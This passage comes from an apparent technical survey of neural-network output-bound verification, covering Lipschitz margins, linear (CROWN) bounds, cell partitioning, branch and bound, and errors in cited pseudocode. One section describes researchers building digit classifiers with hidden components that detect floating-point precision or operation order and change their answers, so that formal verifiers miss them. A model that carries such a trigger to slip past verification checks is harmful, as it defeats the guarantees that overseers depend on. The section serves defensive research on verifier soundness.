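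Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute local constants with a method similar to the maximum-sensitivity calculation. They run the network at the centre of a ball of inputs. At each layer, they bound how fast each neuron's pre-activation can change with the input, then multiply by the ball's radius to get a range for that neuron. The activation's slope usually varies less within this range than it does overall, and the narrower slope limits tighten the bound for the next layer. They pass a matrix from layer to layer that, unlike a list of radii, records how the neurons vary together.

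They tested this on a network with five inputs and 30 layers of 128 neurons. The product bound was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the norm of the gradient at the chosen centre was 0.0015, about 20 trillion times smaller. As they shrank the ball's radius from 5 to 1/3125, their certified bounds fell by many orders of magnitude and approached 0.0015, which no valid bound can go below. The gap is smaller for shallower, trained networks. For a digit classifier with three hidden layers, trained to be robust, they computed how far each test image could change with a guarantee that the predicted digit would stay the same. These distances were on average 6.14 times larger with local constants than with the product bound.

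Using these bounds for cells involves two complications. The first is that Xu and Sivaranjani measure distance with the 2-norm, so their regions are balls, while cells are boxes. The smallest ball that contains a box of radius r with n inputs has radius r√n, and the bound has to cover everything in that ball. Its radius is about 1.4 times the cell's for two inputs, but 28 times for a 28 by 28 image.

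The second is an error in the paper's formula for the upper limit on the slope of tanh, which uses the slope at whichever end of the neuron's range is closer to zero. This is correct unless the range contains zero, where tanh is steepest. For the range [−1, 1], the formula gives 0.42, but the slope at zero is 1. A program that followed the formula could produce a margin that is too small. The general definition just before it, the largest slope anywhere in the range, is correct.

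*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) uses a local Lipschitz constant defined with the infinity norm over a box, so it applies directly to a cell. Computing this constant exactly is also intractable. The CLEVER score estimates it by sampling gradients at random points and extrapolating from the largest ones. But sampled gradients can miss a steep part of the function, just as sampled outputs can. For example, the spike network's slope is 0 at all ten midpoints used earlier, which would suggest a margin of 0.

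A safer approach is to bound the slopes themselves. *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen, 2026) uses interval arithmetic to compute guaranteed limits on a network's outputs and derivatives over a box. In the worked cell, the ranges in the table limit each tanh neuron's slope; neuron 5's, for example, lies between 0.533 and 0.765. Combined with the weights, these limits mean the first output changes at a rate of at most 0.566 with the first input and 1.449 with the second. The margin is therefore 0.1 × (0.566 + 1.449) = 0.202, and the same calculation gives 0.305 for the second output. Both margins are well below the plain intervals' half-widths because the slope calculation adds the five neurons' effects with their signs before taking an absolute value, which preserves much of the cancellation.

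### Linear bounds

The other way to keep the cancellation is to bound each output by a linear function of the inputs instead of by a number. The verifier CROWN and its successor α,β-CROWN work this way. Li and colleagues explain the procedure in their tutorial.

First, two straight lines bound each neuron's activation function from above and below over the neuron's range of pre-activations. If a ReLU's pre-activation z is always positive or always negative, the ReLU is itself a straight line on that range, so the bounds are exact. If z runs from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph and equals u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is αz for any α from 0 to 1. For tanh, if the range doesn't include zero, the bounds are the line joining the two ends of the graph and a tangent, which is the upper bound when z is positive and the lower bound when z is negative.

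The algorithm then works backwards from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. To get an upper limit, it replaces each neuron that has a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron that has a negative weight by its lower line. The result is a weighted sum of pre-activations, which are in turn weighted sums of the previous layer's neurons, so the algorithm can repeat the step until only the inputs remain. It is then easy to find the largest value of this linear function over the box of inputs.

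When two neurons depend on the same input, their contributions to that input's coefficient are added together and can cancel. On the spike network's cell [0.9, 1], the coefficients add up to 50 − 100 + 50 = 0, and the bound is exactly 0, while interval arithmetic gives [−10, 10].

The cell [0.5, 0.6] is a harder case, because the third neuron's pre-activation runs from −0.02 to 0.08. Its upper line is 0.8(x − 0.5), and the first two neurons are linear throughout the cell. Hence

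f(x) ≤ 50[(x − 0.48) − 2(x − 0.5) + 0.8(x − 0.5)] = 1 − 10(x − 0.5),

which is at most 1. For the lower limit, setting α = 1 replaces the third neuron with x − 0.52, and everything cancels to give f(x) ≥ 0. The bound [0, 1] is exact, whereas intervals give [−9, 10].

The lower limit in this cell falls to −4 with α = 0. But α = 1 isn't always best. For a single ReLU with pre-activations from −1 to 2, it gives a lower limit of −1, while plain intervals give 0. The α in the verifier's name refers to optimising these slopes.

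For the worked tanh cell, taking each tangent at the neuron's central value gives this upper limit on the first output:

−2.671 + 0.250(x₁ − 0.1) − 1.208(x₂ − 0.1).

The coefficients are almost the same as the network's slopes at the centre, 0.249 and −1.208. The limit's largest value over the cell is −2.525, only 0.001 above the true maximum. All the bounds for this cell compare as follows:

| Cell bound | First output | Second output | Half-widths |
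|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | −3.458 to −1.924 | 0.637 to 2.171 | 0.767 and 0.767 |
| One common radius | −3.176 to −2.206 | 0.919 to 1.888 | 0.485 and 0.485 |
| One radius per neuron | −3.057 to −2.324 | 1.009 to 1.798 | 0.367 and 0.394 |
| Plain intervals | −3.017 to −2.340 | 1.013 to 1.736 | 0.339 and 0.362 |
| Interval bounds on slopes | −2.892 to −2.489 | 1.099 to 1.709 | 0.202 and 0.305 |
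| Linear bounds | −2.844 to −2.525 | 1.133 to 1.645 | 0.160 and 0.256 |
| True range | −2.818 to −2.526 | 1.148 to 1.627 | 0.146 and 0.240 |

The last two methods do especially well on one small cell of a network with a single hidden layer, because the neurons' ranges are narrow and can be computed exactly. But in deeper networks, the lines for each neuron depend on a range that is itself only a bound. Li and colleagues say that the simplest and tightest way to get these ranges is to run the backward procedure separately for every hidden neuron. Each backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, so this is slow in a large network. The procedure can also bound slopes. Li and colleagues write the gradient calculation as additional network operations and apply linear bounds to those, which gives local Lipschitz constants without using plain intervals.

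Some cells of a ReLU network need no margin. If every neuron stays active or stays inactive throughout a cell, the network is affine there, and each output takes its extreme values at corners. Gründler and colleagues prove that if the same neurons are active at all the corners, the same neurons are active everywhere in the cell. The spike network passes this test on [0.9, 1], so running it at the two ends gives the exact range. But a cell with ten inputs has 1,024 corners, and the number doubles with each further input. With many inputs, it is faster to compute each neuron's pre-activation range by interval propagation and check that none of the ranges contains zero. This check can miss some affine cells but never accepts a cell that isn't affine.

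## How the bound tightens as cells shrink, and what it costs

With interval propagation, the width of a cell bound is at most a fixed multiple of the width of the cell. In their 2020 paper, Xiang and colleagues use this to limit the *excess width*, which is the width of the cell bound minus the width of the true range of outputs from that cell. For a cell of width w and a network with L layers, their limit is

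excess width ≤ ξ^L × ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_L‖ × w,

where ξ is the steepest slope of the activation function and ‖W‖ is a weight matrix's largest row sum of absolute weights.

As in the previous section, each layer multiplies the width of a range by at most ξ‖W‖. The width of a cell's output bound is therefore at most the cell's width times the product of these factors. The same limit applies to the excess, which is the part of that width beyond the true range. The limit is crude because it doesn't subtract the width of the true range.

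Xiang and colleagues' own proof relies on a lemma that is wrong as printed. According to the lemma, the interval bound of a function with Lipschitz constant ξ is at most ξ times as wide as the cell. The spike network is a counterexample, because its Lipschitz constant is 50 but its interval bounds to the right of the spike are 200 times as wide as the cells. The theorem still holds because the layer-by-layer argument gives the right constant, 1 × 200.

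The same constant applies to a whole partition. If the cells lie inside the input set, each cell's bound contains at least one actual output, so no point in the bound is further from the output set than the bound's width. The Hausdorff distance between the union of the bounds and the output set is then at most the constant times the cell width w. Halving w halves this limit and multiplies the number of cells by 2^n for n inputs. Alefeld and Mayer (2000), in *Interval analysis*, give the corresponding result for functions in general and credit the underlying theorem to Ramon Moore.

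### The spike network again

Interval propagation gives these bounds for the spike network, whose true output set is [0, 1]:

| Equal cells | Bound | Hausdorff distance from the output set | Limit (200w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 to 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 2 | −49 to 50 | 49 | 100 |
| 10 | −10 to 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | −1 to 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | −0.1 to 1.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The first split barely reduces the error. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) states that splitting each input into N pieces makes the error at least N times smaller, but this is true only of the upper limit on the error. The error itself can shrink more slowly at first, as it does here, and then catch up.

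The bounds are exact on the cells to the left of the spike, because all three neurons are inactive there. The lower end of the overall bound comes from the cells to the right, where the neurons' contributions cancel and the true output is 0, but interval propagation doesn't account for the cancellation. The value 1.05 comes from the cell [0.5, 0.501]. On this cell, the first neuron reaches 0.021 at the right end and the second is 0 at the left end, and interval propagation combines these values as if they occurred at the same input.

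Alefeld and Mayer give the general rule that interval arithmetic is exact when each variable appears only once in the formula. The spike network's formula uses x three times, and in most networks every input feeds every neuron in the first layer. One remedy, described in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026), is to solve an optimisation problem for each neuron's range. This accounts for the dependence between neurons but requires more computation per cell.

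### Bounds that converge faster

Alefeld and Mayer illustrate a better rate of convergence with the function x − x² on the interval from ½ − r to ½ + r. Its true range is from ¼ − r² to ¼. Plain interval arithmetic treats the two appearances of x as unrelated and gives

[¼ − 2r − r², ¼ + 2r − r²],

which is off by 2r. But the function also equals ¼ − (x − ½)(x − ½), and applying interval arithmetic to this version gives [¼ − r², ¼ + r²], which is off by only r². At r = 0.05 the errors are 0.1 and 0.0025. At r = 0.005 they are 0.01 and 0.000025.

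The second version is a *centred form*, meaning that it expresses the function through the distance from the cell's centre c. The best-known one is Moore's mean-value form,

f(c) + (X − c) f′(X),

where X is the cell and f′(X) is an interval that contains every slope in it. According to *On the evaluation of rational functions in interval arithmetic* (1981), its error shrinks quadratically if the width of f′(X) is at most a constant times the width of the cell. Over a small cell, a smooth function is nearly a straight line, and the form handles the straight part exactly. What remains is the variation in slope, which is proportional to w, multiplied by the distance from the centre, which is also proportional to w.

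Running the network at the cell's centre and adding a margin based on slope limits gives a bound of this kind. For the tanh cell worked through in the previous section, halving the radius from 0.1 to 0.05 around the same centre halves the excess in the first output's half-width with plain intervals, from 0.193 to 0.096. With interval bounds on slopes, the excess falls to a quarter, from 0.056 to 0.014.

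A ReLU network isn't smooth, so the condition on slopes fails wherever a neuron switches on, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 however small the cell is. Linear bounds are exact for a ReLU that doesn't switch within the cell, but when the switch falls in the middle of a pre-activation range of width w, the upper line is w/4 above the ReLU at that point. This error shrinks only linearly as the cells get smaller, although the share of cells that contain a switch also falls. The slow shrinkage hardly matters on the spike network, where linear bounds with suitable slopes already give exactly [0, 1] with ten cells.

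Neumaier (2002) warns in *Taylor forms* that quadratic convergence applies to small cells, and that on a wide cell a centred form can give a worse bound than plain intervals. Neumaier also warns that the true range itself shrinks quadratically near a maximum or minimum, so the bound can stay too wide relative to it. In the example of x − x², the centred form is twice as wide as the true range at every r. Alefeld and Mayer report a proof that no form converges faster than quadratically for functions in general, although faster convergence is possible in some special cases.

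The faster rate can greatly reduce the number of cells needed. To make the error 100 times smaller, a method with linear convergence needs cells 100 times narrower, while one with quadratic convergence needs cells 10 times narrower. With five inputs, that means 10 billion times as many cells for the linear method and 100,000 times as many for the quadratic one. However, each cell takes longer with the quadratic method. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) reports that interval propagation requires about four network evaluations, while linear bounds require a number of evaluations proportional to the number of inputs. For small cells and smooth networks, the reduction in cells outweighs the extra time per cell.

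### Measured times

The 2017 and 2018 papers both measure how running time grows on networks with two inputs. Xiang and colleagues used the five-neuron tanh network on a square of side 1. The product of its norms is 7.67, which gives the limits in the third column:

| Radius | Cells | Limit on the excess width of a cell bound | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 1.53 | 0.044 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.77 | 0.053 |
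| 0.025 | 400 | 0.38 | 0.086 |
| 0.0125 | 1,600 | 0.19 | 0.251 |

The actual excess can be much smaller. In the worked cell, which has radius 0.1, it was 0.68 for the first output.

Xiang and Johnson used plain intervals on a network with seven hidden tanh neurons and a square of side 2:

| Divisions per input | Cells | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.062 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.075 |
| 30 | 900 | 0.143 |
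| 40 | 1,600 | 0.251 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 0.383 |

Both papers show the improvement in tightness only as plots of ever smaller regions, with no figure for the excess.

At first, the times grow more slowly than the number of cells because a fixed start-up time dominates the small runs. After that, each additional cell takes roughly 0.14 milliseconds. At that rate, a network with ten inputs, each divided into ten intervals, would take about 16 days. Halving the cells' width in every dimension would raise that to about 45 years.

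The number of cells a proof needs depends on how far the network's outputs stay from the unsafe region. Suppose this distance is at least m, and let γ be the product of norms and slopes. The union is certain to miss the unsafe region once γw is less than m, so an input range of length s needs slightly more than γs/m divisions, and n inputs need about (γs/m)^n cells. Halving m multiplies the number of cells by 2^n. If the output set touches the unsafe region's edge, there may be no partition fine enough.

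This explains why refinement changed the verdicts in the 2017 paper. The requirement that was left UNCERTAIN by 15 cells but proved by 60 allowed the first output a range only 2.2 wide. The excess was at most 1.53 with 15 cells and at most 0.77 with 60. The robot arm's proof needed smaller cells for the same reason.

### Measuring the remaining gap

Nobody can compute the excess directly, because the true output set is unknown in practice. But the runs at the cells' centres also provide an inner estimate of that set, and comparing it with the outer bound shows how large the excess could be.

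Let S be the set of sampled outputs, Y the output set and U the union of the cell bounds. If every centre lies in the input set, S is inside Y and Y is inside U. Because Y contains S, every point in U is at least as close to Y as to S. So the computable Hausdorff distance from U to S is an upper limit on the unknown distance from U to Y. It also limits how far any point in Y can be from the nearest sampled output. With the maximum-sensitivity method, each cell bound extends exactly one margin from a sampled output, so the largest margin is already a valid limit.

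On the spike network with 1,000 cells, the largest sampled output is 0.975 and the upper bound is 1.05, so the maximum lies between them. This proves that the output stays below 1.2 but not below 0.9. It doesn't settle whether the output stays below 1.02, although the network meets that limit. With ten cells, every sampled output is 0 and the upper bound is 10. This range is much too wide to be useful, except to show that ten runs leave the maximum almost unknown.

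*Optimized Symbolic Interval Propagation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) describes ZoPE, one of the verifiers that work directly on this bracket. ZoPE looks for the largest value of some function of the outputs. In each box, it computes an upper limit with zonotopes (symmetric, flat-sided shapes) and runs the network at the centre to get a lower limit. It then splits the box along its widest input dimension.

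The bracket can stay wide even when the cell bounds are exact. Scholz (2011), in *Theoretical rate of convergence for interval inclusion functions*, gives the example of minimising x² on the interval from 1 − μ to 1 + μ. Interval arithmetic finds the exact minimum, (1 − μ)², but sampling the centre gives 1, so the gap is 2μ − μ² and shrinks only linearly. Scholz proves that the gap shrinks quadratically with a centred form if the sample is taken at the corner where the cell bound is lowest. He considers algorithms of this type suitable for up to about six to ten variables.

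### Union, convex hull or a single box

The result of a partition is a union of boxes, possibly millions. It is often convenient to replace them with their *convex hull*, the smallest convex set containing them all, or with the smallest single box around them. Both are still outer bounds, but they can include large areas that the union excludes.

The network from the first section maps x to (x, |x|) for inputs from −1 to 1, so its outputs form a V. Ten equal cells give ten squares of side 0.2 along the V. The union of these squares is at a Hausdorff distance of 0.1 from the V, and halving the cell width halves that distance. The convex hull and the enclosing box both fill the inside of the V, so their Hausdorff distance from it is at least 0.5 however many cells there are.

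Whether this matters depends on the requirement:

- If the outputs must avoid a small square around (0, 0.8), the union proves that they do. The hull and the box never can, because both contain that point.
- If the second output must be at least the first output minus 0.3, the union and the hull both prove it. The enclosing box fails because it contains the point (1, 0).
- If each output must stay within fixed limits, all three are equally good.

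Using the hull doesn't weaken the safety proof when the safe region is convex, and using the enclosing box doesn't weaken it when the safe region is itself a box with sides parallel to the axes. The robot arm's safe region is such a box, from −14 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 1 to 17 in the second. In the 2020 paper, Xiang and colleagues could therefore report a single box, from −12.03 to 1.12 and from 2.84 to 14.89, and still prove safety.

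A verifier can check the cells one at a time, so it can reach a verdict even when the union is large. The simpler shapes are more useful when another calculation takes the output set as its input. For example, if the network steers a vehicle, the next calculation finds where the vehicle could go. That calculation runs only once if the output set is a single box, but may have to be repeated for every cell if it is a union.

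### Rounding errors

All these bounds assume exact arithmetic, but computers store most numbers in *floating point*, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation. This rounding can make a verifier's bound slightly too narrow. The standard remedy is *outward rounding*, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. With three significant digits, for example, the interval for 1/3 becomes [0.333, 0.334].

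Without such care, a verifier can wrongly certify a classification as safe. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* by attacking MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to give exact answers. They adjusted an image's brightness until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter the network's classification. Then they took an almost-misclassified image within the permitted range and made random changes of around 0.0000002 to its pixels. For some images, rounding errors in the running network changed the classification that MIPVerify had certified.

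Outward rounding solves only part of this problem. It ensures that the interval contains the exact mathematical result, but the deployed network computes a rounded result that depends on the order of operations. In double-precision floating point, (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 equals 1, but (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ equals 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 has no exact representation and rounds to 2⁵³. A verifier that uses the first order gets the interval [1, 1], even with outward rounding. If the deployed network uses the second order, its output is 0, which is outside the proven bound.

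Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this problem affects interval propagation in general. The bound is valid for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of operations and the same precision. If the network's order or precision is unknown, the bound is not guaranteed to hold, and many systems change the order from run to run. Linear bounds have the same problem because verifiers also evaluate them with interval arithmetic.

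They also built networks to exploit the gap. Each classified handwritten digits and had a hidden component that detected the precision or the order of operations and changed the answers. On a graphics processor, one network classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly when it handled ten images at a time, and 0.11 per cent when it handled one at a time. The researchers tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations. All of them missed the component that detected precision and the hardest of the three that detected order.

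These networks were sabotaged, and ordinary ones seem much less vulnerable. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested a verifier that does its own calculations exactly. On three normally trained image classifiers, he found false guarantees only when the changes to the image were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He found none at the sizes people normally test, from 0.141 to 0.3. He then added huge biases to the last hidden layer and cancelled them in the output layer, which barely affected accuracy but greatly magnified the rounding errors. After this change, he refuted 24 of the 9,549 guarantees for one classifier and 7.9 per cent of those for another.

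A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are almost identical. Murray keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and adds a separate limit on how much rounding can change the output anywhere in the region. The same approach would work for a partition, with each cell's margin increased by its rounding limit. Unlike the rest of the margin, this part doesn't shrink to zero with the cells, so it limits how tight the bound can become. Murray's theory covers ReLU but not tanh, whose computed values contain rounding errors, so it doesn't yet apply to the tanh networks in the 2017 and 2018 experiments.

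## Refining cells only where it matters

A uniform grid divides the whole input set equally finely, although most cells do not affect the answer. If the goal is to compute a single box around the outputs, only cells with outputs near the edges of that box matter. If the goal is to check a requirement, only cells that might violate it matter. Adaptive methods start with one large cell and split only the cells that could still change the answer.

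### Letting samples choose the cells

In their 2020 paper, Xiang and colleagues use sampled outputs to decide which cells to split. They took the idea from the Moore–Skelboe algorithm, an older interval method for finding a function's minimum. Their method has the following steps:

1. Run the network on N inputs, chosen at random or on a grid, and find the smallest box that contains all N outputs. This is the *sample box*.
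2. Put the whole input set on a list as a single cell, and bound its outputs by interval propagation.
3. Take a cell off the list. If its bound lies inside the sample box, add the bound to the result and leave the cell whole.
4. If the bound extends outside the sample box and the cell is wider than a chosen tolerance, cut the cell in half, bound each half and put both on the list.
5. If the bound extends outside the sample box but the cell is already within the tolerance, add the bound to the result as it stands.
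6. Repeat from step 3 until the list is empty.

Step 3 saves work by not splitting cells whose bounds lie inside the sample box. Every sampled output belongs to the output set, so the sample box fits inside the smallest box around that set. A bound inside the sample box therefore can't enlarge the final box, and splitting its cell wouldn't make the final box any smaller.

On the spike network with a tolerance of 0.01, uniform bisection produces 128 cells and the bound [−0.78, 1.39]. Suppose one of the samples is the input 0.5, which makes the sample box [0, 1]. After the first cut, interval propagation gives exactly [0, 1] for the left half, so that half needs no further cuts. The right half is still cut into 64 cells, because the bounds on its cells always extend outside the sample box. The method finishes with 65 cells and the same bound.

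The two bounds always agree if the uniform grid consists of the cells that repeated bisection would produce. The method leaves a large cell whole when its bound lies within the sample box. Interval propagation never gives a wider bound for part of a cell than for the whole, so the small cells inside that large cell would also have bounds within the sample box and could not extend the final box.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on the robot arm with 1,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.01 radians. Each angle's range of π/3 takes seven halvings to get below that tolerance, so the uniform grid has 128² = 16,384 cells. The uniform method took 4.43 seconds. The guided method used 397 cells and took 0.14 seconds, about 3 per cent of the time. The two methods produced boxes that were identical to four decimal places.

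The samples affect which cells the method splits, so poor samples make it slower. They don't affect the guarantee, because every cell's bound goes into the final bound and the covering result applies whatever the samples were. For example, with the ten midpoints from the first section as samples, the sample box is the single point 0, and the method splits all the cells around the spike down to the tolerance. It finishes with 72 cells instead of 65, and the bound is again [−0.78, 1.39].

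The stopping rule works well only if the desired result is a box. For the network that maps x to (x, |x|), whose outputs form a V, samples at −1, 0 and 1 give a sample box that includes the inside of the V. After one cut, the bounds for both halves lie inside the sample box, so the method stops with two cells. Their bounds together fill the sample box, so the union is no tighter than a single box.

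### The lost cell

Xiang and colleagues' pseudocode differs from step 5 and, read literally, isn't sound. It removes each cell from the list before examining it. If the cell's bound extends outside the sample box and the cell is already within the tolerance, the pseudocode exits the loop with "Break". It then returns the bounds of the cells it had already stopped refining and of those still on the list. The cell that triggered the break is in neither group, so its outputs can be missing from the result. Both the preprint and the journal version have this fault.

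For example, suppose a network returns its input unchanged on [0, 1], the samples are 0.25 and 0.75, and the tolerance is 0.5. The pseudocode runs as follows:

1. The whole interval has the bound [0, 1], which extends outside the sample box [0.25, 0.75]. Its width is above the tolerance, so the algorithm cuts it into [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1].
2. The algorithm removes [0, 0.5] from the list. The bound [0, 0.5] also extends outside the sample box, but the cell is within the tolerance, so the loop breaks.
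3. The list now contains only [0.5, 1], and the algorithm returns the bound [0.5, 1].

The true output set is [0, 1], so the result misses half of it, including the sampled output 0.25. A verifier that relied on this result would wrongly certify that the output never falls below 0.4. With a tolerance of 1, the algorithm would return the empty set, which satisfies every safety requirement.

The break also ends the refinement of all other cells. The effect depends on the order in which the algorithm takes cells from the list, which the pseudocode does not specify. If it takes the oldest first, all cells still on the list have reached the tolerance when the break occurs. If it takes the newest first, much of the input set may still be in large cells with loose bounds.

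Changing one line repairs both problems. In place of "Break", the algorithm should add the current cell's bound to the result:

U ← U ∪ [u],

where U is the result so far and [u] is the bound. The loop then continues until the list is empty. In the example, the repaired algorithm returns [0, 1].

The program that produced the robot-arm figures may not have the fault. Xiang and colleagues plotted 5,000 random outputs, all of which fell inside the computed bounds, but this test could easily miss a lost cell. One cell out of 16,384 has only about a 26 per cent chance of containing at least one of 5,000 random inputs. Even if it did, the bounds of neighbouring cells might cover its outputs.

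### Splitting the worst cell first

When time is limited, the order of splitting affects how tight the bound becomes. In *Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Efficient Partitioning with Applications in Control*, Everett, Habibi and How (2020) proposed a greedy version that always splits the cell whose bound extends furthest outside the sample box. This cell's bound sets at least one side of the outer box, so splitting it can tighten the result immediately. If this cell's bound lies inside the sample box, so do all the others. The sample box is then the smallest box around the output set, and further splitting cannot improve the result.

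The greedy version can also aim for other shapes. To find a tight convex hull, it splits the cell that extends furthest outside the hull of the samples. To find only the lowest possible outputs, it ignores how far the cells extend upwards.

Everett and colleagues' adaptive version is designed to avoid unnecessary splits in the middle of the input set. It picks the sampled input whose output is closest to the centre of the sample box, then grows a box around that input in small steps. It stops just before the input box's output bound would extend outside the sample box. With two inputs, the rest of the input set forms up to four rectangles, which the greedy method then refines. They left the extension to more inputs for future work.

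Their Algorithm 1 also loses a cell. It removes the cell whose bound extends furthest outside the sample box, checks whether it should stop, and if so breaks without putting the cell back. The result therefore always omits the bound that matters most. Stopping there is intentional because the time budget has run out, so the fix is to add the cell's bound to the result just before the break.

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) addresses the reverse problem of finding the inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. When the budget runs out, its algorithm adds every unprocessed piece of the input set to the outer bound. The bound may be loose, but it still contains every input that leads to the given outputs.

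### Better bounds or better splitting

Everett and colleagues also replaced interval propagation with CROWN's linear bounds, which makes it possible to compare the two improvements. They allowed each method up to 100 bound calculations and averaged the results over ten networks with random weights. The error is the extra area of the bound divided by the area of the true set, so an error of 1 means the bound has twice the true area.

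| Cell bound and splitting | Small network, box | Small network, convex hull | Deep network, box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, no splitting | 77.7 | 9.06 | 8.2 billion |
| Intervals, simulation-guided | 4.06 | 1.49 | 316 million |
| Intervals, greedy | 3.44 | 1.44 | 267 million |
| Linear bounds, no splitting | 3.29 | 1.55 | 242,000 |
| Linear bounds, simulation-guided | 0.012 | 0.109 | 0.203 |
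| Linear bounds, greedy | 0.053 | 0.067 | 0.118 |

On these networks, better bounds helped far more than better splitting. For the small network's box, switching from intervals to linear bounds reduced the error of the simulation-guided method by a factor of about 330, while switching to greedy splitting reduced it by only 15 per cent. A single linear bound over the whole input set was slightly tighter than the bound from 100 interval calculations. With linear bounds, greedy splitting improved the hull and the deep network's box but made the small network's box more than four times worse.

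The spike network shows why the two improvements work well together. After one cut at 0.5, linear bounds with suitable slopes give exactly [0, 1] for both halves. If the sample box is also [0, 1], the guided method finishes with two cells, compared with 65 for interval bounds. If the samples miss the spike, it finishes with 16 cells and still gives exactly [0, 1]. With interval bounds, most of the cells are wasted on the flat part to the right of the spike.

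The table favours linear bounds somewhat, because it counts calculations and a linear bound takes longer to compute than an interval one. On the robot arm, Everett and colleagues gave each method two seconds and measured the error of the convex hull. With intervals, greedy or adaptive splitting had 80 per cent less error than the simulation-guided method. Using linear bounds with adaptive splitting cut the remaining error to about a fifth, for a total reduction of 96 per cent. Some of the gain from splitting probably comes from targeting the hull, since the simulation-guided method stops splitting cells that lie inside the sample box but outside the hull.

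With four inputs and ten outputs, even the best combination left an error of 552 after 100 calculations. If this is again a ratio of volumes, it is less extreme than it looks, because a box with 1.9 times the correct width in each of ten dimensions has more than 600 times the correct volume.

### Splitting until the requirement holds

A verifier that only has to decide whether a requirement holds can stop splitting a cell as soon as the cell's bound satisfies the requirement, however loose that bound is. With intervals, proving that the spike network's output stays below 1.5 takes 65 cells, while proving that it stays below 4 takes 17.

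This approach is called *branch and bound*. The verifier α,β-CROWN expresses the requirement as F(x) > 0 for every x in a box, where F could be the gap between the output and its permitted limit. Li and colleagues describe the search in their 2026 tutorial:

1. Take a batch of boxes from a stack, which at first contains only the whole input box.
2. Compute a linear lower bound on F for each box in the batch.
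3. Discard the boxes where the bound proves that F is positive.
4. Cut each of the others in two and put both halves on the stack.
5. When the stack is empty, report that the requirement holds.

This algorithm can't lose a cell, because a box leaves the stack only if it has passed or if its two halves replace it.

α,β-CROWN usually looks for a counterexample before doing any of this. It starts from many inputs and moves each one in the direction that reduces F fastest, keeping it inside the permitted box. If this fails, the verifier tries to prove the requirement with a single bound over the whole box. It starts splitting only if that fails too, and it continues to look for counterexamples in the smaller boxes. If it reaches its time limit first, the result is inconclusive.

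When a requirement fails, visiting the boxes in a good order can lead a verifier to a counterexample much sooner. The order matters little if the requirement holds, because every box has to pass. In *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) rank the subproblems by how many splits produced them and how badly their bounds violate the requirement. Across 690 image-classification problems, their method was up to 25 times faster than existing verifiers on handwritten digits and up to 80 times faster on small colour photographs. The benefit was greatest on problems that had a counterexample.

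### Which input to cut

With several inputs, the verifier also has to choose the direction of each cut. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side of the box. This works poorly if the longest side belongs to an input that barely affects the output.

The linear bound provides a better guide at almost no extra cost. If the lower bound on F is a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b, α,β-CROWN can cut the input i with the largest value of

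|aᵢ| × (uᵢ − lᵢ),

where lᵢ and uᵢ are the limits of that input. This is how much the bound changes from one side of the box to the other. In the tanh cell worked through earlier, the linear upper bound on the first output had coefficients of 0.250 and −1.208, and both sides were 0.2 long. The scores are 0.05 and 0.24, so the verifier would cut the second input.

Li and colleagues say they often prefer this rule, but it doesn't always help. The score measures how much the bound varies, not how loose it is. If F is linear, the bound is already exact and no cut can improve the overall minimum, however high the scores are.

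Running the network at a box's corners can also guide the cuts. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Each network's four inputs are the other aircraft's relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical speeds, and the time until the aircraft are close horizontally. The network chooses one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb". Katz and colleagues wanted to find every advisory the network could give in each cell.

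The algorithm first runs the network at the cell's corners. If the corners produce different advisories, the algorithm splits the cell without calling the verifier. It splits only along the inputs where the advisory changes from one corner to the next. If all the corners produce the same advisory, there could still be a different one inside the cell, so the algorithm calls the verifier, which can establish whether the cell has a single advisory. Checking the corners first reduces the number of slow verifier calls.

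They compared this with two simpler strategies, on the full problem and on a version in which the other aircraft's vertical speed was fixed:

| Strategy | Simplified problem | Full problem |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform grid of the smallest cells | 235.5 seconds | about 16,000 seconds (estimated) |
| Cut every input at each split | 21.9 seconds | 2,500 seconds |
| Use the corners to choose the cuts | 5.5 seconds | 656 seconds |

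The corner strategy was about 24 times faster than the uniform grid on the full problem. With many inputs, there are too many corners to check. Katz and colleagues suggest using gradients to choose the cuts in that case, but they don't expect the overall method to work for inputs such as images.

### Splitting neurons when there are many inputs

Splitting the range of one input barely changes the bounds for an image classifier. Suppose a neuron gives equal weight to all 784 pixels of a small image, and each pixel can vary by the same amount. Halving the range of one pixel narrows the neuron's range by less than 0.07 per cent. Halving the neuron's range would require halving the range of every pixel, which produces far too many boxes.

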